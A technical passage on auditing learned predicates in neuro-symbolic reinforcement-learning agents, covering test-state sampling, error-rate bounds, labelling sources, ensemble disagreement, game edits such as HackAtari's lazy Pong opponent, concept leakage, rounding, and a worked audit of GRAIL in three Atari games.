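Bortolotti and colleagues also applied the ambulance edit to the driving systems. F1 on the actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks. These scores are averages over several actions, so they can't be used to work out how often the ambulance would have driven at a pedestrian.

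### Choosing the states

States recorded from the finished agent are the easiest to collect and the right ones for estimating how often a predicate is wrong in current use. But a cautious agent's recordings may contain no state with both an enemy and a fire. The auditor should add states from a random policy or from early versions of the agent and, if the simulator allows it, construct others, such as an enemy beside a fire, an enemy at 19 pixels and another at 21, or an enemy half hidden by a ladder.

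An experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, suggests how much the choice of policy for collecting test states can matter. A simulated robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal, and an imperfect detector judged whether the car had reached a pillar. The car learned to do the task well with each of three methods for using the detector's output, but on recordings of a car driving at random, only one method accurately tracked which stage the task had reached. The uncertain cases were those where the car was just about close enough to a pillar to count as touching it. Li and colleagues believe that the trained cars avoided these cases by driving closer. An auditor who tested the detector only on a trained car's recordings would have seen few of them.

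Results for each group of states should be reported separately, because an overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a rare group. If a predicate is wrong in 10% of the states with both dangers and 1% of all others, and both dangers occur together in 0.5% of the agent's states, the overall error rate is about 1.05%.

Precision measured on a constructed sample doesn't carry over to the game. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent in an office of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The agent's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both on squares with coffee and on squares without. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the office, the agent stands at a coffee machine 200 times, and the sensor fires on 198 of those visits. It also fires on 106 of the 10,600 other visits. When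 the sensor fires, there is therefore coffee about 65% of the time (198/304). On a test set with equal numbers of squares with and without coffee, precision would have been 99%.

The auditor can avoid this mistake by reporting the error rates for true and false cases separately, then combining them, weighted by how often the agent encounters each kind of case.

### Setting the cut-off

A good predicate can score badly because of the cut-off. The agent's original, correct valuation function for `near_enemy` is sigmoid((20 − d)/5), where d is the distance to the enemy, so it equals 0.5 at 20 pixels. If the written definition is "within 15 pixels", a cut-off of 0.5 produces false alarms for every enemy between 15 and 20 pixels away. A cut-off of 0.73 removes them all. An auditor should therefore compute F1 at several cut-offs. A predicate with the right meaning but a shifted boundary scores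 well at one of them, while a swapped predicate scores badly at all of them. The auditor then has to report the result on fresh states, because the best cut-off for one sample depends partly on chance.

Some systems apply a cut-off when they run, and a poor choice can prevent learning. Parac and colleagues trained agents to fetch coffee with sensors whose detections were right 80% of the time. When the software accepted any detection with a probability above 0.7, the agents learned the task. With a cut-off of 0.9, the software rejected every detection, because none had a probability above 0.8, and the agents learned nothing useful.

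A logic-based policy with soft values applies no cut-off when it runs, so a predicate can have a high F1 and still have little effect on the policy's actions. Suppose `near_enemy` is 0.6 whenever an enemy is near and 0.4 whenever none is. At a cut-off of 0.5, its F1 is 1.00. But with no fire nearby (`near_fire` at 0.1), the invented agent's probability of jumping is 0.62 with an enemy near and 0.58 without one. If the values were 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities would be 0.67 and 0.54. Alongside F1, the auditor should report the predicate's average truth value in states where it really holds and in states where it doesn't.

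### How many labelled states are enough

Suppose an auditor labels n independent states and finds no errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of this is (1 − e)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once e exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/n, or about 1% for 300 states.

An error rate of 1% is less reassuring than it sounds. In an episode of 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one error is

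1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An extractor that makes no errors on 300 labelled states could still make a mistake in most episodes. To be confident that at least 95% of 100-step episodes contain no error, the auditor must show that the error rate is below about 0.05% per step, which takes around 5,800 labelled states with no errors.

| Clean states | Upper bound on error rate | Chance of an error in 100 steps, at the bound |
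|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,800 | 0.05% | 5% |

A single observed error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The bound also applies to each group of states separately, so 20 states with both an enemy and a fire, all labelled without error by the predicate, are still consistent with an error rate of about 14% in that group (for samples this small, the exact formula gives slightly less than 3/n). For 95% confidence that ten predicates all meet their bounds, the auditor needs to use 5.3/n for each.

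These figures assume independent samples, but video frames aren't independent. Three hundred consecutive frames may show the same enemy walking across the same platform, and if the extractor recognises it once, it will probably recognise it every time. It is safer to take one frame from each of 300 episodes. Dependence also changes the share of episodes that contain a mistake. If a detector's mistakes come from unusual-looking enemies and each lasts for a whole level, far fewer than 63% of episodes contain a mistake, but each of those episodes contains a hundred mistakes.

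### What predicate errors do to a trained agent

Li and colleagues' main subject was what happens when an agent has to rely on such detectors. Their agents followed reward machines, the diagrams of a task's stages, without being able to see for certain whether the event that leads to the next stage had happened. Training used the true rewards. Three methods kept track of the current stage:

- The naive method turned each detection into yes or no and moved through the diagram accordingly.
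- Independent updating kept probabilities, and treated every detection as new evidence.
- The third method trained a network to predict the stage directly from everything the agent had observed.

In one task the agent drove along a road with a traffic light, collected a package and drove home. It had only a forward-facing camera, so it couldn't see the light's colour when it reversed into the junction. The chance of red was usually below 50%, so the naive method recorded "no red light crossed". Agents trained with this method often reversed through the red light to save time, even though the true rewards included a delayed penalty for it. Agents trained with the other two methods waited for green.

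An average score would hide this fault. Suppose the light is red in 40% of the states where the agent is reversing. A predicate that always returns "not red" is right in 60% of those states, and far more often over the whole drive, but its recall for red lights while reversing is zero. A better network couldn't fix this, because the camera image doesn't show whether the light is red. An auditor with labels from the simulator should note for each error whether the observation contained enough information to avoid it.

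Keeping probabilities caused a different problem. In another task, a cleaning robot started in the foyer and had to make sure three kitchen chores were done, each of which had a one-in-three chance of being done already. With independent updating, the robot treated every moment in the foyer as a fresh one-in-three chance, so after five moments its belief that a given chore was done had risen to 1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87%. The robot often wandered about outside the kitchen and never went in. The naive method got this task right only because "done" was less likely than not, so it assumed that nothing was done and sent the robot into the kitchen.

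The third method did well on every task, but it needed training data labelled with the true stage. Li and colleagues warn that such data may be too scarce for some real tasks.

Parac and colleagues measured how errors add up over longer tasks. Their agents had to visit a series of locations in order, with sensors at 80% confidence. The agents did well with up to three locations, got worse with four, and mostly failed with five.

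In a separate test, simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes replaced the artificial noise. The average F1 over the eight classifiers was 0.84. The classifier for mail scored 0.95, and the one for the squares that the agent had to avoid scored 0.59. The 0.59 is the important score for an auditor, and the average alone would have hidden it. With these classifiers, even agents with a correct, hand-made reward machine fell short of the best performance.

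### Where the labels come from

The simulator is the best source of labels if the auditor has access to it. Code can easily apply the written definition to the true positions in thousands of states. In Bortolotti and colleagues' benchmark, the software chooses the objects in each synthetic driving scene before drawing the image, so the labels are correct by construction and rare combinations are as easy to produce as common ones. The main risk is circularity. If the extractor and the labels both use the same program to read positions from a game's memory, comparing them will never reveal a mistake in that program.

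People can label images that don't come from a simulator. The dashcam dataset BDD-OIA comes with labels for 21 predicates, including pedestrians and red lights, and its test set has 4,572 images. Human labelling is slow, and "near" is a matter of opinion unless the definition gives a distance. At least two people should label some of the same states without seeing the extractor's output, since it makes little sense to expect a predicate to agree with human labels more closely than people agree with each other.

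Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are much cheaper than human labellers. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label frames from the traffic-light task by asking it for the colour of the agent's cell. Without any training on the task, GPT-4o was nearly as useful for tracking the stage as a detector trained on true labels. But the task used a flat grid with a few solid colours, and busy frames are harder to read. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues cite Wüst and colleagues (2025) for the finding that these models can get even basic visual concepts wrong, and Debole and colleagues (2025) for the risk that the models' labels add substantial noise to training.

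Newer models may do better, so an auditor should first measure the chosen model's error rate on a few hundred frames with known labels. With little extra effort, the auditor can also ask the model about each frame several times in different words and have a person review the frames where its answers disagree.

Errors in the labels limit what a test can establish. Suppose an extractor is wrong in 1% of states, a model that labels them is wrong in 3%, and the two make their mistakes independently. They disagree in

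0.01 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.99 ≈ 3.9%

of states. A perfect extractor would disagree with the same labels in 3%, so the raw figure is nearly useless for telling a good extractor from a perfect one. But if a person reviews the 39 or so disagreements in every 1,000 states, the review will uncover 9.7 of the extractor's 10 errors on average. That is a very good return on 39 labels. It gets worse if both networks struggle with the same small or half-hidden enemies, because they will then agree on the wrong answer. The person should therefore also check a random sample of the agreements.

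### Comparing extractors when nobody has labels

The extractor's own confidence reflects how firmly the network has settled on a meaning for a predicate, which is no evidence that the meaning is the intended one. The swapped extractor, for example, can give `near_enemy` a value of 0.99 for every fire. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, point out that existing systems tend to settle during training on just one of the meanings that give the right outputs, and to do so with high confidence.

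A better approach is to train several extractors until they all perform equally well, run them on the same states, and see where they disagree. Suppose one extractor for the jumping agent is correct and another is swapped. For a lone enemy, one reports "enemy only" and the other "fire only". If we average their outputs, each report gets a probability of 0.5, and the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is

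−(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit

When neither danger is near, both extractors output "neither" and the entropy is 0. Disagreement between the extractors therefore identifies, without any labels, the states where the predicates' meaning is unsettled.

Ordinary retraining may produce the same shortcut every time, so the bears method adds a training term that pushes the extractors towards different meanings while they keep getting the right outputs. In theory, it may need one extractor for each map that preserves the outputs, or 27 for the jumping agent. According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, 5 to 10 are enough in practice.

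The averaged predicates are for diagnosis and shouldn't control the agent. For a lone enemy, `near_enemy` and `near_fire` both average 0.5. If the software treats them as independent, the probability that both are false is 0.25. The agent would then walk into a quarter of the lone enemies it met, whereas each extractor alone would make it jump every time.

Van Krieken and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, avoid this with a single network, NeSyDM, that can represent links between predicates. It starts with every predicate's value hidden and fills the values in step by step, so it can first set `near_enemy` and then set `near_fire` to match. They compared it with the other methods on a version of the handwritten-digit addition task that has shortcuts. Calibration error is the gap between a method's confidence and its accuracy, and lower is better.

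| Method | Correct sums | Correct digits | Calibration error for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, one extractor | 98% | 43% | 69 |
| bears, several DeepProbLog extractors | 99% | 43% | 37 |
| NeSyDM, better-calibrated version | 99% | 71% | 5 |

With bears, the system misread digits as often as before but was much less confident in its readings, as intended. NeSyDM also read more digits correctly. On a harder version with only even-even and odd-odd pairs, it read just 20% of digits correctly and had a calibration error of 3, so a well-calibrated extractor can still be wrong most of the time.

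On the dashcam task, the calibration error was 16 for bears, 19 for NeSyDM and 39 for a single extractor. Marconato and colleagues therefore slightly overstate NeSyDM's performance for this task when they describe it in their overview as matching or improving on bears in calibration. All three methods had an F1 below 0.20 on the predicates.

These tasks had a fixed set of images and a correct answer for each. In reinforcement learning, training five extractors takes five full runs, and each agent gathers its own states, so the auditor has to compare the extractors on a common set of states. If the rules were also learned, the auditor must first match the predicates across runs, because `p3` in one run may correspond to `p7` in another.

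Disagreement among equally good extractors is strong evidence that the task leaves the meaning open, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the meaning is right. Extractors that perform perfectly must agree if the task has no shortcuts, but they can also agree because they all took the same shortcut. Bortolotti and colleagues observed in their work on joint shortcuts that learned rules tend to be simpler than the true ones, and extractors could have a similar bias towards simple solutions. Suppose 90% of training runs for the jumping agent end in the merged extractor, because detecting danger of any kind is easier than telling two kinds apart. The probability that five runs all produce it is then 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. In that case, the auditor would see complete agreement on a predicate that confuses fires with enemies.

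An auditor with a budget for only a few labels should use most of them on states where the extractors disagree and the rest on a random sample of the other states. Marconato and colleagues found that repairing shortcuts took fewer labels when people were asked about the predicates that were most uncertain under bears than when the questions were chosen by a single extractor's uncertainty. Even a large labelled sample can't separate two things that always occur together in it. If every enemy in the game has a shadow and nothing else does, an extractor that detects nearby shadows gets an F1 of 1.00 for `near_enemy`. To expose the error, the auditor needs a state in which the shadow has been removed but the enemy remains.

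## Changing the world and the symbols to see what a predicate responds to

When two things always appear together, such as an enemy and its shadow, no number of recordings can show which one a predicate responds to, so the auditor has to change something.

An auditor can test grounding by changing the state, for example by moving an enemy or erasing its shadow, and watching the predicates. The auditor can also overwrite a truth value on its way from the extractor to the rule layer and watch the action, but this does not test grounding.

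### Changing one property of the state

1. Choose a state and a property with a written definition, such as "an enemy is within 20 pixels".
2. Make a copy of the state that differs only in that property.
3. Run the extractor on both versions and record every predicate, not just the one named after the property.
4. Repeat with the other properties switched on and off, then do the same for each of them.

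The extractor passes if the predicate named after the property crosses its cut-off in the right direction and no other predicate crosses its own.

Testing the invented jumping agent this way takes four edits, and the table shows which predicate changes under each. The swapped extractor labels enemies as fires and fires as enemies, while the merged one labels every danger as an enemy.

| Edit | Should change | Swapped extractor | Merged extractor |
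|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy arrives, no fire near | `near_enemy` | `near_fire` | `near_enemy` |
| Enemy arrives, fire near | `near_enemy` | `near_fire` | nothing |
| Fire arrives, no enemy near | `near_fire` | `near_enemy` | `near_enemy` |
| Fire arrives, enemy near | `near_fire` | `near_enemy` | nothing |

The swapped extractor fails every edit. The merged extractor passes the first, adding an enemy to an empty scene, which is probably the edit most people would try. An auditor who tests `near_enemy` only that way will approve the merged extractor.

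The auditor has to look at the predicates because the actions don't reveal the swap. With a fire 31 pixels away, moving an enemy from 31 pixels to 9 raises a correct `near_enemy` from 0.10 to 0.90. In the swapped extractor, `near_enemy` stays at 0.10 and `near_fire` rises instead. The probability of jumping rises from 0.54 to 0.67 with both extractors.

For k properties, the full procedure needs k × 2^(k−1) edits, which is 4 for two properties but 5,120 for ten. With that many edits, it makes sense to start with predicates that lead to the same action. The auditor should also edit properties that no predicate is supposed to detect, such as shadows and colours. These tests pass if nothing changes.

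If the extractor reads a stack of recent frames, the edit has to appear in all of them. Otherwise an enemy that has moved 22 pixels between two frames may seem to be moving very fast.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

In Pong, the game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues, who built the SCoBots agents, ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle every tenth frame. The correlation between the two positions was 99.6%.

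Researchers found the problem by reading a SCoBots decision tree, whose inputs are named relations between objects. The decision they traced depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. They suggest that the tree relied on the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen. Ordinary neural agents did the same, but nobody could see it. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice, marked the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played properly.

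To test the suspicion, they made the opponent in Pong invisible but let it keep playing. The SCoBots tree had scored 17.2 and a neural agent 16.4, on a scale from −21 to 21. With the opponent invisible, both fell to about the level of random play (−20.7).

However, neither agent had trained without a visible opponent, so unfamiliar input could explain some of the collapse when the opponent was hidden. A second version, Lazy Enemy, reduces this problem by keeping the opponent visible. After returning the ball, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This breaks the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball just when the agent needs to know where the ball is.

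Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) ran this version in *HackAtari*. Neural agents trained on the original game scored 16.0 on it and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. As a control, agents trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1 against it, so the edited game isn't too hard. Random play scores −20.1 in the edited game, so the agents trained on the original game probably still got some use from the ball.

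To fix the problem, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the SCoBots inputs and trained again. The new agents scored 17.5 in the original game and could also play with the opponent hidden.

The relations in the Pong tree were correctly grounded. Their positions came from the game's memory, and "distance between the paddles" measured that distance. The policy used the wrong relation, and readable rules helped to reveal this. But the same correlation between the ball and the opponent's paddle could hide a misgrounded predicate. Suppose a network computes `ball_above` from the opponent's paddle. A labelled sample would show errors only in the few frames where the ball and the opponent's paddle are on different sides of the player's own height. Reading the rule `up :- ball_above` would not reveal the problem, because the rule would look sensible, yet the predicate would be wrong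 much of the time against a lazy opponent.

### Simplified games

HackAtari makes such edits by overwriting bytes of the game's memory while it runs. In Freeway, for example, setting ten bytes to zero turns every car black. Pong, however, stores the opponent's position in two places, and overwriting the wrong one has no effect because the game restores it at the next step. A test that passes when a predicate does not change would then pass even though the edit had failed. The auditor should therefore confirm from the screen that each edit took effect.

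The collection grew from 50 variations of 16 games in 2024 to more than 224 variations of over 33 games a year later. Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used it to test agents on games that were, for the most part, easier than the ones they had trained on. If an agent does badly in a harder game, the difficulty may be to blame, but that excuse is not available when the game got easier. These are their Pong scores for neural agents trained with six different algorithms:

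| Algorithm | Original Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six collapsed. IMPALA, which also uses a more complex network, barely changed, so training on Pong does not force an agent to rely on the opponent. (Delfosse and colleagues had to run IMPALA on a separate machine with different software. In Boxing, its score and confidence interval were identical before and after the boxers switched positions. That may be a coincidence, but it is also what an edit that hadn't taken effect would look like.)

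About 130 people tested whether the variations were easier. Each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation. Human scores were higher on the variation in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other neural agents did even worse.

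Some of the edits would make good tests for a learned predicate. When the player's boxer turned red, PPO's score in Boxing fell from 99 to −1. A `near_enemy` network trained on pixels could depend on colour in the same way. Agents that received object positions were insensitive to colour changes. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But agents with object inputs still did badly in most games where the edit changed the gameplay, so correct inputs are not enough.

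A lower score doesn't show what went wrong, either. In Kangaroo, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0 when the monkeys and coconuts were removed. The agent had never learned to climb, but the drop could easily be mistaken for evidence that it had misperceived the ladders. *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) reports that PPO and DQN agents averaged over 14,000 points in the original game by punching monkeys, without once reaching the second floor. To test grounding, an auditor should compare predicate values in the same frame before and after the edit, and only then consider the score.

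### Overwriting a predicate

The second intervention leaves the world alone.

1. Stop the policy after the extractor has produced its truth values.
2. Overwrite one value and keep the rest.
3. Work out from the written rules what the action probabilities should now be.
4. Let the software continue, and compare.

The policy passes if the two agree for every predicate and every value tested.

With an enemy 9 pixels away and a fire 31 pixels away, the auditor sets `near_enemy` to 0:

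| | Correct extractor | Swapped extractor |
|---|---|---|
| `near_enemy`, `near_fire` before | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.90 |
| P(jump) before | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| P(jump) after, according to the rules | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| P(jump) after, from the software | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Both pass. The swapped agent's action doesn't change, and under the rules it shouldn't, because `near_fire` is high and is enough on its own for a jump.

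No choice of values would help, because once the auditor has overwritten every predicate, the action depends only on those values and the rule layer. The result is the same for any extractor, including one that outputs random numbers. The test does establish that the deployed software follows the printed rules and that nothing else affects the action. It is therefore a quick way to detect an undisclosed neural network. If a network supplies 70% of the final probabilities, as in the earlier blending example, the same overwrite lowers the chance of jumping by about 4 percentage points instead of 14.

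Overwriting predicate values can reveal something about grounding if the new values are the true ones. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes intervenability, which a model has if its answers improve as someone corrects more of its concepts. For example, when the swapped agent is 9 pixels from a lone fire and 31 pixels from an enemy, it reports 0.90 for `near_enemy` and 0.10 for `near_fire`. Correcting `near_enemy` to 0.10 lowers the probability of jumping from 0.67 to 0.54, even though the fire is just as close. The true correction makes the agent play worse, which should not happen if the other predicates are right.

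But if the auditor corrects `near_fire` as well, the probability returns to 0.67 and the symptom disappears. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a 2023 study of teams of reinforcement-learning agents, tested its agents by replacing their concept estimates with the true values from the environment. For the jumping agent, replacing every estimate at once would hide the swap, while correcting one predicate at a time exposes it. An auditor who knows the true values can also compare them with the extractor's output directly, but the corrections show which errors affect the action.

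### Truth values that carry more than their name

A predicate can pass the tests so far and still mislead, because a soft truth value can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose some enemies are asleep and the agent should jump only at those that are awake, but it has no predicate for whether an enemy is awake. Training on reward can raise `near_enemy` to 0.95 for awake enemies and lower it to 0.55 for sleeping ones. At a cut-off of 0.5 the predicate is still always right, with an F1 of 1.00. But with no fire near, the agent jumps with probability 0.68 at an awake enemy and 0.61 at a sleeping one, a difference that readers could not infer from `jump :- near_enemy`.

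Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an input and then predict a final answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compared several ways of training them. In joint training, the concept predictor and the answer predictor learn together from concept labels and answers. In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the answer predictor then learns from its outputs. In independent training, the answer predictor learns from the true concepts.

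*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) showed that a concept bottleneck can let through information beyond the concepts it is supposed to represent. The paper tested models that graded arthritis from knee X-rays using only one of ten medical concepts. A predictor given that concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, so they must have been using other information in the X-ray about the grade.

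Margeloiu and colleagues found that sequential models beat the true concept by small margins for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other. This hints that sequential models have an incentive to leak, although the researchers thought such models had none and considered independent training the safest.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential models can leak. They trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two outputs. Both concepts are false for every image, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A soft output reflects how close an image lies to the network's boundary for "4", which gives some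 information about which other digit it is.

In another of their experiments, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent properties held, but the model had concepts for only two. When those two agree, they settle the answer, and when they differ, yes and no are equally likely. A model using only those two properties can therefore reach an AUC (the chance of ranking a random yes above a random no) of at most 0.875. The jointly trained soft model reached 0.999, so its concept values also carried information about the third property.

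An extractor trained only on reward is in a worse position than any of these models, because its training resembles joint training without the concept labels. Nothing penalises it for packing useful information into whatever predicate is available. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, ran an experiment with nearly the same logic as the jumping agent, in which the answer was yes if either of two concepts was true. When they gave the concept labels very little weight, the outputs for the first concept came to resemble the answer more than the concept itself. The equivalent for the jumping agent would be `near_enemy` coming to mean "some danger is near".

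### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues define leakage using mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example with sleeping enemies, suppose an enemy is near in half of all states, half of those enemies are awake, and there are no fires. Jumping is then right in a quarter of states, so there are 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the right action. Learning the true value of `near_enemy` leaves 1 bit of uncertainty when an enemy is near and none otherwise, or 0.50 bits on average. The true value therefore carries 0.31 bits about the right action. The soft value determines the right action completely, so it carries all 0.81 bits, and the additional 0.50 bits are leakage.

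Their concepts-task score is based on this difference, and their interconcept score on the corresponding difference between pairs of concepts. They report that both scores strongly predict how models behave when people correct the models' concepts. But these quantities are hard to estimate from real data. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found in synthetic tests that the stability of the estimate depends on which classifier is used.

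Other measures need only prediction scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains two simple classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts and one from the model's. It starts with the least relevant concepts and adds more, and leakage is present wherever the model's concepts give the higher F1. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests. The first shuffles the concepts, and a model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than chance. The second replaces the model's own concept values with the true ones and treats a drop in accuracy as a sign of leakage. A policy doesn't come with labels for the correct actions, so an auditor would need the right action in each state, or at least the action of a trusted reference policy.

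A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two richer designs, and 0.002 for a fourth, all from single training runs. The fourth scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so an auditor who relied on the score would prefer the model whose concepts explain least.

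These measures don't detect the swap either, so an auditor can find no leakage in a policy that labels every fire an enemy. Together, the swapped predicates carry exactly the same information as the correct ones, and in a plain average one predicate's gain cancels the other's loss. Replacing all the jumping agent's values with the true ones doesn't change its actions.

### Rounding truth values to 0 or 1

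The obvious remedy is to round the predicate's value. After rounding, `near_enemy` is 1 for both awake and sleeping enemies, and the agent jumps at both with probability 0.69. The 2025 paper *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes models that predict from rounded concepts as having an improvised information bottleneck.

Parisini and colleagues hold that no leakage is possible if the concepts are rounded and the two halves train independently. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an input. Rounding also can't restore a predicate's meaning if training has already changed it. If reward had pushed `near_enemy` down to 0.45 for sleeping enemies, the rounded predicate would mean "an awake enemy is near". But the main benefit of rounding for an audit is that this fault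 shows up on labelled states as missed enemies, whereas the difference between 0.95 and 0.55 did not. If a rounded predicate matches its definition in every state, it carries no information beyond that definition.

Rounding also makes the rule layer finite, so a program can list the action probabilities for every combination of truth values, even with ten predicates.

The loss in performance depends on what the predicates leave out. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with the missing property, true yes-or-no values cap the AUC at 0.875, down from 0.999. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concepts are usually missing in practice, so some leakage is benign and even necessary, as long as the model still performs well when people correct its concepts. This argument is reasonable when the goal is accuracy, but it helps less when someone has to prove that the agent treats all nearby enemies alike.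 For that purpose, it would be better to add a predicate for sleeping enemies, or to have a separate network handle them and record how much it contributes to the decision.

Rounding also removes some harmless information. The soft `near_enemy` encodes how far away the enemy is, which an agent may use well. With a fire 31 pixels away, the soft agent jumps with probability 0.61 when an enemy is at 19 pixels and 0.59 when it is at 21. After rounding, these probabilities become 0.69 and 0.52, so a position error of 2 pixels now matters a good deal, and the auditor needs more test states close to the boundary.

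Developers can run the same policy with and without rounding its predicates' truth values in an afternoon, and they need no labels. If the score stays about the same, the policy didn't need the intermediate values, and the developers can ship the rounded version. If the score collapses, the rules were relying on something that their predicates don't name. In either case, the audit has to cover the version that will run, because results for rounded predicates are weak evidence about an agent that still uses soft ones.

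## A worked audit of learned spatial predicates in three Atari games

GRAIL suits these checks because it learns the meaning of `left_of_ladder` from reward, while the predicate's name and the rules around it stay fixed. Shindo and colleagues tested it on Kangaroo; on Seaquest, where a submarine has to rescue six divers; and on Skiing, where a skier steers between flags. *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis by Rößler (2025), describes an earlier version. The thesis leaves out Skiing but, unlike Shindo and colleagues' paper, shows what the predicates look like after training on reward alone.

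### What the networks can get wrong

GRAIL starts from *BlendRL* and replaces the hand-written valuation functions for spatial predicates with small neural networks, one per predicate. Each network receives only the player's position relative to one object, scaled by the width W and height H of the screen:

Δx = (x_player − x_object) / W
Δy = (y_player − y_object) / H

The screen measures 160 by 210 pixels, so a player 40 pixels to the left of a ladder and level with it has Δx = −0.25 and Δy = 0. The network passes these two numbers through layers of 64 and 32 units and outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. It is very small by current standards, with 2,305 adjustable weights.

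This design rules out many faults. The network receives no pixels, so it can't respond to colours or shadows. OCAtari supplies the objects, so `close_by_enemy` can't respond to divers unless OCAtari mislabels them. The network can still learn the wrong relative positions for its predicate.

### Templates from a language model

To keep each predicate's meaning close to its name, Shindo and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet each write a Python "proxy function" for every spatial predicate. The prompt template in Rößler's thesis lists the game's rules, the sizes of the objects and the predicate's purpose, such as going right to reach the ladder.

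One proxy printed in the paper makes `left_of_ladder` true if the player is anywhere to the left of the ladder and at most 8 units above or below it. The units have to be pixels, because the scaled positions never exceed 1 and would always satisfy the second condition. Rößler's prompt uses pixels, and the software presumably converts between pixels and scaled positions.

During training, the software compares each network with its proxy on a grid of 49 × 49 = 2,401 relative positions. If the proxy's value is v̂ and the network's is v, the penalty at that point is

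−v̂ · ln v − (1 − v̂) · ln(1 − v)

Where the proxy is 1, a network output of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an output of 0.1 costs 2.30. The average over all points and predicates is the alignment loss, L_CA. Training minimises

L = L_RL + (1 − γ · t/T) · c · L_CA

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, c sets the strength of the alignment, and t/T is the fraction of training completed. The constant γ (unrelated to the one in the soft "or") sets how far the alignment fades. With c = 0.3 and γ = 1, the weight on L_CA is 0.3 at the start, 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end, by which time only reward shapes the predicates.

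The grid is coarse, with points 6.4 pixels apart horizontally and 8.4 vertically, so the printed proxy is true in a single row, at 24 of the 2,401 points. Ladders are 8 pixels wide, so an auditor needs a finer grid than the one used in training to check `on_ladder`.

### Two stages of training

Learning predicates and rule weights together is circular. The agent can't identify useful rules until it has learned what their predicates mean, but the predicates get feedback only through the rules. Shindo and colleagues therefore split the training.

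In the first stage, which lasts 10 million steps, the rules choose every action and their weights stay fixed. There are no enemies. In Kangaroo the agent earns reward only for reaching the joey, and in Seaquest only for rescuing all six divers. The second stage brings back the enemies and trains a neural policy, along with the module that blends it with the rules, for another 60 million steps. In this stage, completing a level earns 20 points and any other reward counts as 1.

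The paper describes the spatial predicates as frozen in the second stage, but it also shows a `close_by_enemy` learned in that stage, and the agent could hardly have learned it earlier, when the game had no enemies. According to Rößler's clearer account, only the predicates in the action rules were frozen, while those in the blending module were still being learned. An inventory of this agent needs to record the stage in which each predicate was learned.

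### Returns with and without alignment

The table gives average first-stage returns over three training runs, with standard deviations. Higher is better, so in Skiing the best score is the one closest to zero.

| Source of the spatial predicates | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no alignment | 1,280 ± 372 | 953 ± 14 | −5,086 ± 128 |
| Learned, aligned to Claude's proxies | 3,625 ± 36 | 981 ± 162 | −5,021 ± 22 |
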